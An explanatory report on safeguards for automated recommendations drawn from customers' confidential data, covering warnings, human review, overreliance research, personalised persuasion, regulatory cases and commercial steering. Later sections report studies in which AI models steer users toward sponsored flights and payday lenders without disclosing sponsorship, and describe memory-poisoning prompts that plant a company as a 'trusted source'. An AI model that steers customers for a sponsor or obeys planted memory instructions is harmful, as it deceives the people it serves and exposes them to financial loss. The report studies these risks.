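# Warnings and human review for automated recommendations based on confidential customer data

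## What are these recommendations, and what safeguards are attached to them?

An automated recommendation is software-generated advice to a particular customer about what to choose or do, whether or not the software can also carry it out. Banks, insurers, shops, health services and the companies behind general chatbots now produce such recommendations from confidential customer data. These data are records that outsiders cannot normally see, such as transactions, medical notes or past conversations. The software may misread the records or favour the company that runs it, so providers and regulators place safeguards between the recommendation and the customer's action. These safeguards range from a line of small print to a conversation with an adviser.

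For example, a customer has £20,000 in a savings account, and her bank's app includes an assistant that reads her account history. The history shows that her salary exceeds her spending by about £500 a month and that she has not touched her savings for two years. The assistant recommends moving £15,000 into a fund that tracks the stock market. She plans to use the money as a deposit on a flat next spring, so a fall in share prices over the winter could leave her short. Nothing in her transactions shows this plan, and the recommendation would be sensible for many people with the same history.

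The customer is invented, but banks have announced similar assistants. *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* (Jones, 2025) describes one that would help customers manage spending, savings and investments in the bank's mobile app and refer them to human experts when needed.

### Advising, managing and acting

The damage a wrong recommendation does depends partly on what the software can do next. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) distinguishes advice-only systems from robo-advisers. An advice-only system leaves the customer to choose and carry out the action. If the bank's assistant is advice-only, the £15,000 stays where it is until the customer moves it herself.

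ChatGPT's personal finance feature is a current advice-only system. OpenAI released it in May 2026 and extended it in June to users in the United States on the paid Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can read the balances, transactions, investments and debts in accounts the user connects, but it cannot change anything in them. It can also store what the user mentions in conversation, such as a loan from parents or a plan to buy a car. OpenAI shows the effect of this data by comparing two answers to a user who wants help saving a little more over the next few months. Without account data, the chatbot lists ordinary tips about takeaway meals and unused subscriptions, whereas with the data it reports that the user spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between the start of February and early May, and proposes a cap of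 $450 a month.

Automated recommendations outside banking work the same way but use different records. A health service's software can use diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, while a shop's software can use orders, returns and searches.

A robo-adviser uses an algorithm to choose an investment portfolio based on a customer's details, and often manages the portfolio afterwards. In the savings example, the customer would answer questions about her income, her goals and how much loss she could bear. The service might then assign her 70% shares and 30% bonds, buy them, and sell some shares whenever a market rise pushed their proportion too high. She would make one large decision at the start and few later on. The service would have information about the flat only if its questionnaire covered when she needs the money.

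An AI agent can act for the customer as well as advise. Customers of the British bank Starling can ask its AI agent, by voice or text, to move money or open a savings pot, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK’s Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools to Improve Financial Management* (2026). Some agents come from outside the firm that holds the money. The American investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which trade using criteria the customer has set (Mills, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, 2026).

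Mills wrote that review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial services regulator, and it ends with seven recommendations to the FCA's board. It also contains a five-step scale of autonomy, defined by what the human still does. The top two steps matter most for agents. The human is an "approver" at the fourth step and authorises key actions that the software has prepared. The software acts within limits fixed in advance at the fifth step, and the human is an "observer" who looks at the results.

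Fewer people say they would use these services when the AI has more control over their money. For Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. It showed some of them a service much like the one in the savings example. When the AI looked at income, spending, savings and future plans and suggested options, 34% said they would probably or definitely use it. That fell to 28% when the AI could move money with permission, and to 20% when it could move money alone under rules set beforehand.

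### The safeguards, in the order a customer meets them

The earliest safeguard is human review, in which an employee or professional checks the recommendation, and can change it, before the customer sees it. The bank can also add software checks at this stage, such as making the assistant answer from a store of approved documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, group the two together because both can improve the information, whereas later measures try to change how the customer responds to it. (A hallucination is a plausible output that is unfaithful to its source or to the facts.) Neither check would necessarily help the customer in the example. A reviewer who reads the same account history as the assistant will also find no mention of the flat.

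A general warning usually appears with the recommendation. It is a notice that the system is an AI, may be wrong or may be biased, and its wording is the same whatever the system recommends. OpenAI's page on the finance feature, for example, includes the warning that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

A specific cue applies to a particular answer or type of answer. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish cues that arise from the response, such as a cited source or a highlighted phrase in which the model has low confidence, from cues about a category of content, such as the knowledge that AI systems often get numbers or policy terms wrong. The bank could highlight the fund's annual charge because the assistant had failed to match it to the fund's own documents, or it could print a note next to the recommendation saying that account histories do not show planned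 purchases. Both are specific cues, but only the note points to the error in this case, because checking the charge would tell the customer nothing about her deposit.

If the software can act, it may next show a confirmation prompt, which stops the action until the customer approves it. In the second version of the service that Yonder/FCA tested, the AI presented each proposed action for the customer to approve or reject. The third version had no such screen, and the AI notified the customer afterwards. An advice-only system has no action of its own to interrupt, although the bank's ordinary payment screen may do a similar job. If a prompt shows only the amount, the destination and a button, the customer can confirm that she wants the transfer, but the prompt may not lead her to consider when she will want the money back.

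At that point she may prefer to talk to someone. Human consultation is a conversation between the customer and a person before the customer acts. Unlike in human review, the customer takes part and can supply facts that no record contains. An adviser who asked what the savings were for would quickly learn about the flat.

The last safeguard is review on request, when the customer complains after the event and someone with authority examines the recommendation again. It can lead to compensation, but it cannot put the deposit back in time for the purchase. It also depends heavily on who supplied the advice. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (August 2026), general-purpose chatbots fall outside FCA regulation, while tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be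 protected'* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, the free UK service for complaints about financial firms, told the broadcaster it could not take complaints about unregulated AI-generated advice. So a customer who pasted her bank statements into a general chatbot and received the same recommendation could lose this safeguard.

### Doubting, checking and following

Most of these measures are meant to change what happens between reading a recommendation and acting on it. Blanchard and colleagues divide that process into three parts. Skepticism is when the customer recognizes that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which a customer can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is the effect of the recommendation on the customer's decision.

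Skepticism, verification and reliance can vary independently. Suppose the customer reads the recommendation late in the evening and feels uneasy about putting most of her savings into shares. She intends to look into it, but the approval button is on the screen and the bank has never let her down, so she presses it. She was skeptical, but she verified nothing and relied on the recommendation completely. Suppose instead that she opens the fund's website, finds that the charge and past returns match what the assistant gave her, and goes ahead with more confidence. She attempted verification but missed the error, because she checked the fund and the mistake was about her. She might also have refused the recommendation out of a general dislike of AI, which would have saved the deposit without any verification.

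This makes experiments on safeguards harder to interpret. A researcher who records only that a customer moved the money cannot tell whether the customer ignored the warning, doubted the answer but never checked it, or checked the wrong thing. Each failure needs a different remedy. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly.

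Safeguards should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. Researchers call following a wrong recommendation overreliance, but rejecting a right one is also a mistake. Suppose 100 customers receive the fund recommendation and it suits 80 of them. If everyone follows it, 20 people make a mistake. Now add a warning so alarming that half of the customers refuse, including half of those the fund suits and half of those it doesn't. Ten people still follow bad advice and 40 turn down good advice, so the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 50. Some mistakes may do more harm than others (losing a house deposit is worse than missing a year of growth), so the count alone does not settle whether the warning was worthwhile. But a fall in the number of people who follow the software is not enough to show that a safeguard works.

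Investors in this market can lose out by refusing good advice. Mills cites FCA figures showing that, among UK adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% held three-quarters or more of it in cash. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points over no advice. The same chatbot did harm when the researchers instructed it to promote the worse fund. Always distrusting the chatbot would have protected participants who were given the bad advice, but would have deprived the others of the benefit of the good advice.

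### How many people use AI in this way

A minority of UK consumers use AI for personal finance. Yonder/FCA found that 92% of consumers carried out at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and that 16% of those people used AI for one or more of them. Of these AI users, 72% wanted explanations or summaries, and 61% asked for suggestions about what to do. Fewer shared private records, with 24% uploading personal data or documents such as bank statements and 14% giving an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That last group is about 2% of all the consumers surveyed, but 13% of all consumers would be willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data.

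Across six types of product, from current accounts to investments, between 62% and 80% of those who had used AI said they compared its advice with other information. Between 13% and 21% said they spoke to a real person at a financial firm, and between 14% and 25% said they followed the AI's suggestion. Respondents could give more than one answer, so some of those who followed the advice had presumably compared it first. These figures are self-reported and at best show how many people tried to check the advice, because nobody tested whether the comparisons would have exposed a mistake.

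Mills uses the same survey to sort consumers into four groups, and this grouping calls for similar caution. He labels 7% of them "over reliant", meaning that they lack confidence with AI yet trust it to admit ignorance or to avoid misleading them. The label describes their attitude, and none of them was observed following a wrong recommendation in the survey.

Yonder asked people what a consumer could do if something went wrong after they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Only 40% correctly answered that the consumer would have no formal route of complaint, and 21% chose a route that does not exist. Among people who already used AI for their finances, and so were most exposed to the risk, 41% chose a non-existent route, about twice the share among the general public.

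The FCA's second survey of 2026, on 24 July, covered a narrower population: 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them within a year. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if AI advice failed. Most did know that AI can give inaccurate information (73%) and that the sources it cites need checking (86%). Yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on the output of AI alone. If every respondent answered the questions on checking sources and on relying on AI alone, at least 24% understood the need to check but still thought it fine to rely on AI alone.

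## How does a recommendation based on a customer's own data go wrong?

The bank's advice to put £15,000 into shares was wrong because the account history did not mention the flat. A fuller record would have prevented that mistake, but the software also has to work out what the customer needs and turn that into a recommendation, and the customer has to understand it. An error at any one of these steps can leave her with bad advice.

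### The record

Some parts of a customer's record go out of date faster than others. *Measuring Financial Advice* (2021) describes an investment dealership that updates its clients' financial data every business day but may wait up to a year to update the questionnaire about their circumstances. If the savings customer filled in such a questionnaire in January and decided in February to buy a flat, the software could base its recommendations on an up-to-date balance but outdated plans for the rest of the year.

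People who use a general chatbot often supply their own information, and they leave things out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Most had a chatbot to help. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Access to a medical record could fill some of these gaps, but the record would not include symptoms that had only just started.

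### The need

The bank's assistant inferred from two years without a withdrawal that the customer would not need her savings soon. It could have asked her instead, but a question helps only if she can answer it in the software's terms. Many people could not say whether they prefer growth stocks (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) or value stocks (companies whose shares look cheap).

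Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested how well a chatbot identifies an investor's preferences by asking questions. They recruited 64 people at a university and used data from 60. Each participant read a short description of an imaginary investor, which implied three investment preferences without listing them, and then answered the chatbot's questions as that investor. The chatbot, which ran on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, correctly identified 70% of the preferences on average. Guessing would have produced 50%, and a human financial expert who interviewed a few participants in the same way identified 85%.

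The results behind this average differed widely between investors. For an investor who wanted growth in healthcare companies, the chatbot matched the expert at 78%. For a risk-taker who wanted undervalued companies, it reached 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. Some of these failures began when participants confused growth and value stocks. In others, the model recorded a preference that contradicted what the participant had told it, which happened more often when the participant sounded unsure or gave conflicting answers.

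The participants then discussed four stocks with the chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same imaginary investor, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.110 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor and 0.310 with one that used the interview. For the chatbot that used the interview, the average was 0.481 when it had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.228 when it had not, which means that participants in the latter case tended to rank unsuitable stocks above suitable ones.

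That last figure is weak evidence that personalisation based on a wrong profile is worse than no personalisation. Only 29 people took part in this comparison, and the interview failed for a minority of them. The researchers also did not randomly assign the failures, so a participant who misunderstood the imaginary investor may have confused the chatbot and then ranked the stocks badly for the same reason.

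### The answer

Even if the bank learns that the customer needs her money in the spring, the model that writes the recommendation may give this fact very little weight. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) looked for this problem by inventing 1,000 clients and asking four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. The clients differed in age, income, savings, risk tolerance and how long they could leave the money invested. Ross and Lo varied these characteristics almost independently so that they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income.

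Ross and Lo fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the recommended portfolio from the client's characteristics, then measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. They did not mark the recommendations right or wrong, because reasonable advisers disagree about the best portfolio for a given client. In most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight. Clients who called themselves aggressive got shares, and those who called themselves conservative got bonds. Age and the investment timeline had some influence, and income had very little. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse".

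They also scored how unevenly each model weighted the characteristics, by adding up the squares of each characteristic's share of the weight. The score is 0.20 if five characteristics each carry 20%, and 0.65 if one carries 80% and the other four carry 5% each. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, scored 0.78 when deciding how much to put into shares. The newer models scored lower overall, and GPT-5.4, the most capable of them, spread its weight more widely than the rest.

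Web search helped unevenly. It cut GPT-4o's score for cash and savings by 65% but raised its score for shares by 16%. It also made the three newer models recommend more similar portfolios to different clients, apparently because their searches returned the same current products.

A heavy weight on risk tolerance means that a customer who describes herself as adventurous but needs a house deposit in eight months could receive much the same portfolio as an adventurous customer with thirty years to wait. She would struggle to notice, because the explanation can mention her timeline even when it barely affects the portfolio. The weighting alone does not prove that any one of the 1,000 portfolios was unsuitable.

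Models can also give different answers to nearly the same facts. In the medical trial, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A model's answer can also contradict information published by the firm that runs it. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They point out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent and confident, so the wording may give the customer no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

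### The reading

Even a correct answer can fail to influence the customer's decision. Bean and colleagues designed their trial to measure this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. They collected 600 responses from each group.

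When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios without a participant, the models' responses included at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the rate was between 66% and 73%. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

The fall from about 95% to about 70% is consistent with participants leaving out symptoms. The second fall is larger, and it happened after the chatbot had already suggested a correct condition. The chatbots suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so participants had to choose between them. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

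The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the participants with chatbots. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants with chatbots chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

These models were already old when the trial appeared in February 2026, the participants were not ill, and the chatbots had no access to anyone's records. A service that can read a patient's history might avoid some of the first drop, but it has no obvious advantage in preventing the second.

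Participants in the investment experiment had similar difficulty judging what they were told. They rated the personalised chatbot at 5.72 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the chatbot that had no information about their needs at 5.76. Takayanagi and colleagues asked a separate group to compare two personalised chatbots, one extroverted and one conscientious. This group was more willing to use the extroverted chatbot (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7), although their stock rankings were further from the expert's after talking to that one.

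In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people answering questions still relied on a chatbot even when they could also search the web. A warm conversational style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who used traditional web search did not.

### Does a personalised answer seem more trustworthy?

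Confidential data may also change how a customer responds to a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is good. Experiments have given little support to the idea that personalisation raises trust, and their results are mixed on whether it changes decisions. It is still plausible that a customer would conclude, after an assistant correctly states her salary and last month's spending, that it understands her finances and that its advice is sound.

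*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people in the UK judged a budget for flood defences in an invented city. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. The chatbot used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for about half of the participants it explained them with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's tone, which was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

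Participants noticed the personal references but did not trust the chatbot more because of them. The plain chatbot, without warmth or personal references, reduced their confidence in the experts the most. Adding personal references alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both personal references and warmth, the chatbot reduced confidence about as much as the plain version did.

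Decisions hardly differed between the versions of the chatbot. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation with each version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. A large shift against expert advice can therefore follow a conversation with a chatbot even without personalisation. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds after just thinking again. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI were more likely to side with the chatbot, even though they trusted its competence less.

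Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, did find an effect on decisions. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again. In the personalised version, the chatbot had to connect every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job, income or household. With personalisation, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Personalisation also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking.

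These participants reported that the personalised chatbot had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the chatbot's moved the most towards it, partly because they had the most room to move, but they were less inclined to think its ranking was correct. Less experienced investors also seemed easier to influence, although this result was exploratory.

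Personalisation changed how participants ranked the companies, but there is no good evidence that it made them more willing to invest in the chatbot's favourite. The researchers also asked participants to rate how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. The favourite's score rose by 17.5 points with personalisation and 16.0 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two experiments may disagree because they used different personal facts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that adding references to a person's hobby, which has no bearing on a flood budget, may have diluted the argument. Age and income are relevant to an investment, so an argument that mentions them sounds relevant too. But Rahman and colleagues had assigned the chatbot's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. The chatbot used the participant's circumstances to defend whichever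 order it was given, and would have used the same circumstances to defend the reverse. All three companies were reasonable choices, so participants who changed their ranking did not make a mistake, and the result is evidence of influence rather than overreliance.

A bank's assistant is more like the investment chatbot, because it too would use facts that matter to the decision. But participants in both experiments had typed in their personal details shortly before the conversation, so neither experiment tested a firm that already held years of someone's records and could surprise them with an accurate summary. For now, a bank should not assume that personalisation is harmless because customers' trust ratings have stayed the same, since the rankings in the investment experiment changed even though trust did not.

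### What outsiders cannot check

Confidential data makes errors harder for other people to find. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, anyone can look up the right one. But a friend of the savings customer cannot tell whether moving £15,000 into shares is good advice without knowing what is in her file, and neither can a journalist or researcher. Even the bank's employees need permission to see the file before reviewing the recommendation. Ross and Lo could detect a pattern because they had invented the clients and could compare 1,000 of them, whereas a customer sees only her own recommendation.

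Errors can last a long time in these conditions, as they did at the American robo-adviser Betterment. It offered tax-loss harvesting, a service that sold funds that had fallen in value, so that customers could use the losses to reduce their tax bills, and bought similar funds to keep their portfolios much the same. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), two coding errors switched the service off for customers who had turned it on.

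One error stopped two databases from exchanging information properly and affected at least 150 accounts from April 2016 until January 2019. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015 until June 2018. Customers were unlikely to notice either error, because the only sign was that some trades didn't happen, and customers never expected those trades on any particular day. Betterment learned of the first error when an outside investment adviser asked about it, and of the second when a client did.

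The company then handled both discoveries badly. It told customers by email that the database error might have made them miss some opportunities in 2018, although it already knew the error had lasted nearly three years. It wrongly concluded that the trust account error had harmed nobody, so it did not notify the other customers.

The order also covers two problems that were not coding errors. Betterment had reduced how often it scanned accounts, from every trading day to every other day, while continuing to advertise daily scanning. It had also limited the service for customers who combined its own portfolio with one from another manager. This limit protected them from a possible tax problem, but Betterment did not tell them about it. The SEC calculated the losses from each cause:

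| Cause | Customers or accounts that lost out | Potential tax benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent scanning | About 25,000 | About $1.9 million |
| Limits on combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | About $1 million |
| Two coding errors | At least 700 | About $1.1 million |

In total, the problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost customers about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The coding errors affected a small fraction of those accounts but caused over a quarter of the loss. They cost about $1,600 per account on average, while the change in scanning cost about $76 per customer.

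Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, which went into a fund to compensate customers, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Betterment (2023) responded that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested for customers and that it expected the median payment to be under $100. This is consistent with the order, since most affected customers had lost out only through the less frequent scanning.

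Any automated service can repeat one fault across every account of the same type, so the Betterment case is relevant to chatbots even though its software was not one. Safeguards that depend on the customer can also miss this kind of fault. When the software failed to act, no recommendation appeared on the screen, so Betterment had nothing to attach a warning or a confirmation prompt to.

### Measured losses and possible ones

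The Betterment order estimates what real customers lost in missed tax savings. Most of the experiments do not measure losses. Ross and Lo's clients and the patients in the medical trial were fictional, and the participants who ranked stocks did not have to buy them. These studies identify errors that could cost people money or damage their health, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs or how severe it is.

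Surveys are closer to real decisions but measure them less precisely. Rahman and colleagues cite research by NerdWallet, an American personal finance company, in which nearly a third of people who had followed financial advice from AI said it had hurt their finances. These people were judging the effect themselves and could not know how they would have fared with different advice or none.

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, measured spending directly by giving 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

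The groups with chatbots spent more than the group with ordinary search. The increase was largest with the chatbot told to steer, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. Zac and Gal report that the extra money did not buy better products, judging by Amazon's user ratings. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, though, and a shopper might value a familiar brand for reasons they do not capture.

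The participants with chatbots spent more partly because the chatbots favoured established brands, whereas Amazon's own search tended to favour best sellers. These participants also reported less trust and found the task harder. The two ordinary chatbots raised spending without being told to, so the problem is what the models recommend by default. Giving such a chatbot a perfect record of a customer's past orders would not necessarily remove its preference for expensive brands.

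## Who can manipulate a recommendation, and how far does it move customers?

Steering means designing or altering a recommendation to serve someone other than the customer. This can happen in three ways. The provider can favour products it is paid to recommend, a third party can plant instructions in material that the assistant reads or remembers, or someone can put false entries into the customer's data.

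Different parties could be responsible for the £15,000 recommendation in the savings example. The bank might earn more from its own fund than from the customer's savings account. A fund company might have got its name into her chatbot's memory. Or somebody might have changed the risk tolerance in her file from cautious to adventurous. She would see much the same screen in each case.

### Providers that favour what pays them

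Financial firms steered customers long before they had chatbots. Greubel and colleagues cite a study of India's life insurance market, in which agents working on commission recommended unsuitable policies when another available policy would have left the customer better off whatever happened.

A firm can still profit from steering customers when a robo-adviser replaces the salesperson. In June 2022 the SEC settled with three subsidiaries of the American broker Charles Schwab over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that Schwab advertised as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees. Every portfolio kept part of the customer's money in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid customers. For example, if a $50,000 portfolio held 10% in cash, the bank would have $5,000 to lend. If it earned three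 percentage points more than it paid, it would make $150 a year from a customer who was charged no advisory fee.

The SEC found that between 2015 and 2018 Schwab told customers that a disciplined method of building portfolios determined how much cash their accounts held. Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave customers with less money for the same risk. Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. A customer could see the cash in her account, but comparing it with another Schwab customer's account would not have made her suspicious, because that account held cash too.

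A company that uses a language model can try the same thing by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the customer types anything. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Each model acted as a travel site's booking assistant and recommended one of two flights. One cost nearly twice as much as the other, and its airline paid the site a commission. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not order it to. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so one model's results do not reliably predict another's.

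The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off. The researchers wrote some requests with details that suggested a well-off customer and others with details that suggested a poor one. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to the well-off customers and 49% of the time to the poor ones. The models had to infer wealth from these details, but a bank's assistant could use the customer's financial records.

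In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two from OpenAI. For one of the OpenAI models, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also varied the customer's stated wealth and the site's commission. At a commission of 1%, the model recommended the expensive flight 15% of the time to a customer with $500 and 93% of the time to a customer with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points. If a firm gave such a model access to bank balances, the model would recommend expensive options to richer customers more often, even if nobody at the firm had planned this. Claude 4.5 Opus, however, treated richer and poorer customers almost alike.

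In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they left out prices 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus rarely recommended the expensive flight in the first test, but in this one it did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight. A customer could therefore verify every fact in such an answer without learning that the model was steering them to a sponsor.

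The worst results concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. The customer described serious money troubles, and the system prompt named some lenders to promote if this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, while every other model in this test did so at least 60% of the time. The rate was 96% for the open-weight models and 100% for the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that mentioned a lender or this type of loan, even if it advised against it, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that such cases were rare.

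An instruction to act only in the customer's interest helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A firm that adds this instruction would have to test whether it works.

Customers did better by changing their own request. Maier and colleagues added a sentence asking the assistant to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI ones. The table may not account for most of the drop, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced the rates to 2% and 7%, respectively.

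This remedy suits flights better than savings. The researchers had supplied both flights, but a bank's assistant might list only the bank's own funds. The cheapest fund would still be a bad place for a deposit that the customer needs in the spring. She would also have to suspect steering before she thought to ask.

The percentages in these tests are uncertain because another language model classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same replies from open-weight models, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%. The share fell sharply after the request for a table, whichever model judged the replies.

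These experiments also go further than the advertising that the large chatbot companies say they carry. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show labelled advertisements below its answers to users on the Free and Go plans, and Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. The paper found no publicly documented system that auctions advertising space inside the answer. But a travel site or bank that builds an assistant on one of these models writes its own system prompt, which customers do not normally see.

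### Instructions planted by outsiders

An outsider can steer a recommendation without the provider's knowledge. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to do this through the memory of general AI assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

A company can add a button to a web page that promises an AI summary of an article. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which includes both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may later treat it as the user's own preference. When the reader asks where to invest her savings weeks later, the stored instruction can influence the answer.

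Outsiders can also hide instructions in a document, email or web page that the assistant reads, or persuade people to paste in a request that contains them. Microsoft counted only the links. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All came from real businesses rather than criminals. Some prompts didn't just claim that the company was trustworthy but tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free software generates the buttons, so a company can add one to its website without any particular skill.

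Microsoft counted attempts, and its figures do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result. Microsoft wrote that the attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that several behaviours reported earlier could no longer be reproduced after it improved its protections. The report's accounts of ruined businesses and misled parents are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links, so it has a reason to publicise them, although that does not make the count wrong.

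A bank assistant that answers only from approved documents should be harder to manipulate in this way than a general chatbot that browses the web and remembers past conversations. Users of many general assistants can inspect stored memories and delete any they do not recognise, but few would think to check after a plausible recommendation. The company that runs the assistant may not notice the conflict of interest either, in which case it cannot disclose it.

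### False entries in the customer's data

False entries can lead an assistant to recommend the wrong thing even when it follows its instructions perfectly. Microsoft warns that outsiders can inject false facts as well as instructions into an assistant's memory. Its published examples were about the companies, such as their expertise or product features, rather than the user's circumstances, so they are poor evidence of how often anyone falsifies a customer's profile.

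One false entry could have a large effect, because most of the models in Ross and Lo's tests relied heavily on stated risk tolerance. Someone such as a salesperson with a target to meet, or a fraudster who had got into the account, might need to change only that field in the savings customer's record. The assistant would then explain that shares suit an adventurous investor, which would be consistent with the false entry.

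An employee who reviewed the recommendation would see the same false entry. The customer is better able to notice the error, but only if the bank shows her the facts behind the recommendation. If the bank told her that the advice assumes an adventurous investor, she could correct that. Deliberate and accidental errors look alike in the file, so the bank would need a record of changes to find out who changed the entry and when.

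### An experiment with a right answer

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend, but not how customers respond. To study customers' responses, researchers need a decision in which one choice is clearly worse. Otherwise, they cannot tell harmful steering from a difference of taste. Greubel and colleagues used two index funds in their experiment that track the same index but charge different fees.

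The choice looks like a trade-off, but it has a right answer once the investor has fixed the amount she will invest. Suppose fund A charges 1 for each purchase and takes 4% of the final value, while fund B charges 2 for each purchase and takes 2%. If she invests *x* in each period, the fees leave her with:

- fund A: (*x* − 1) × 0.96
- fund B: (*x* − 2) × 0.98

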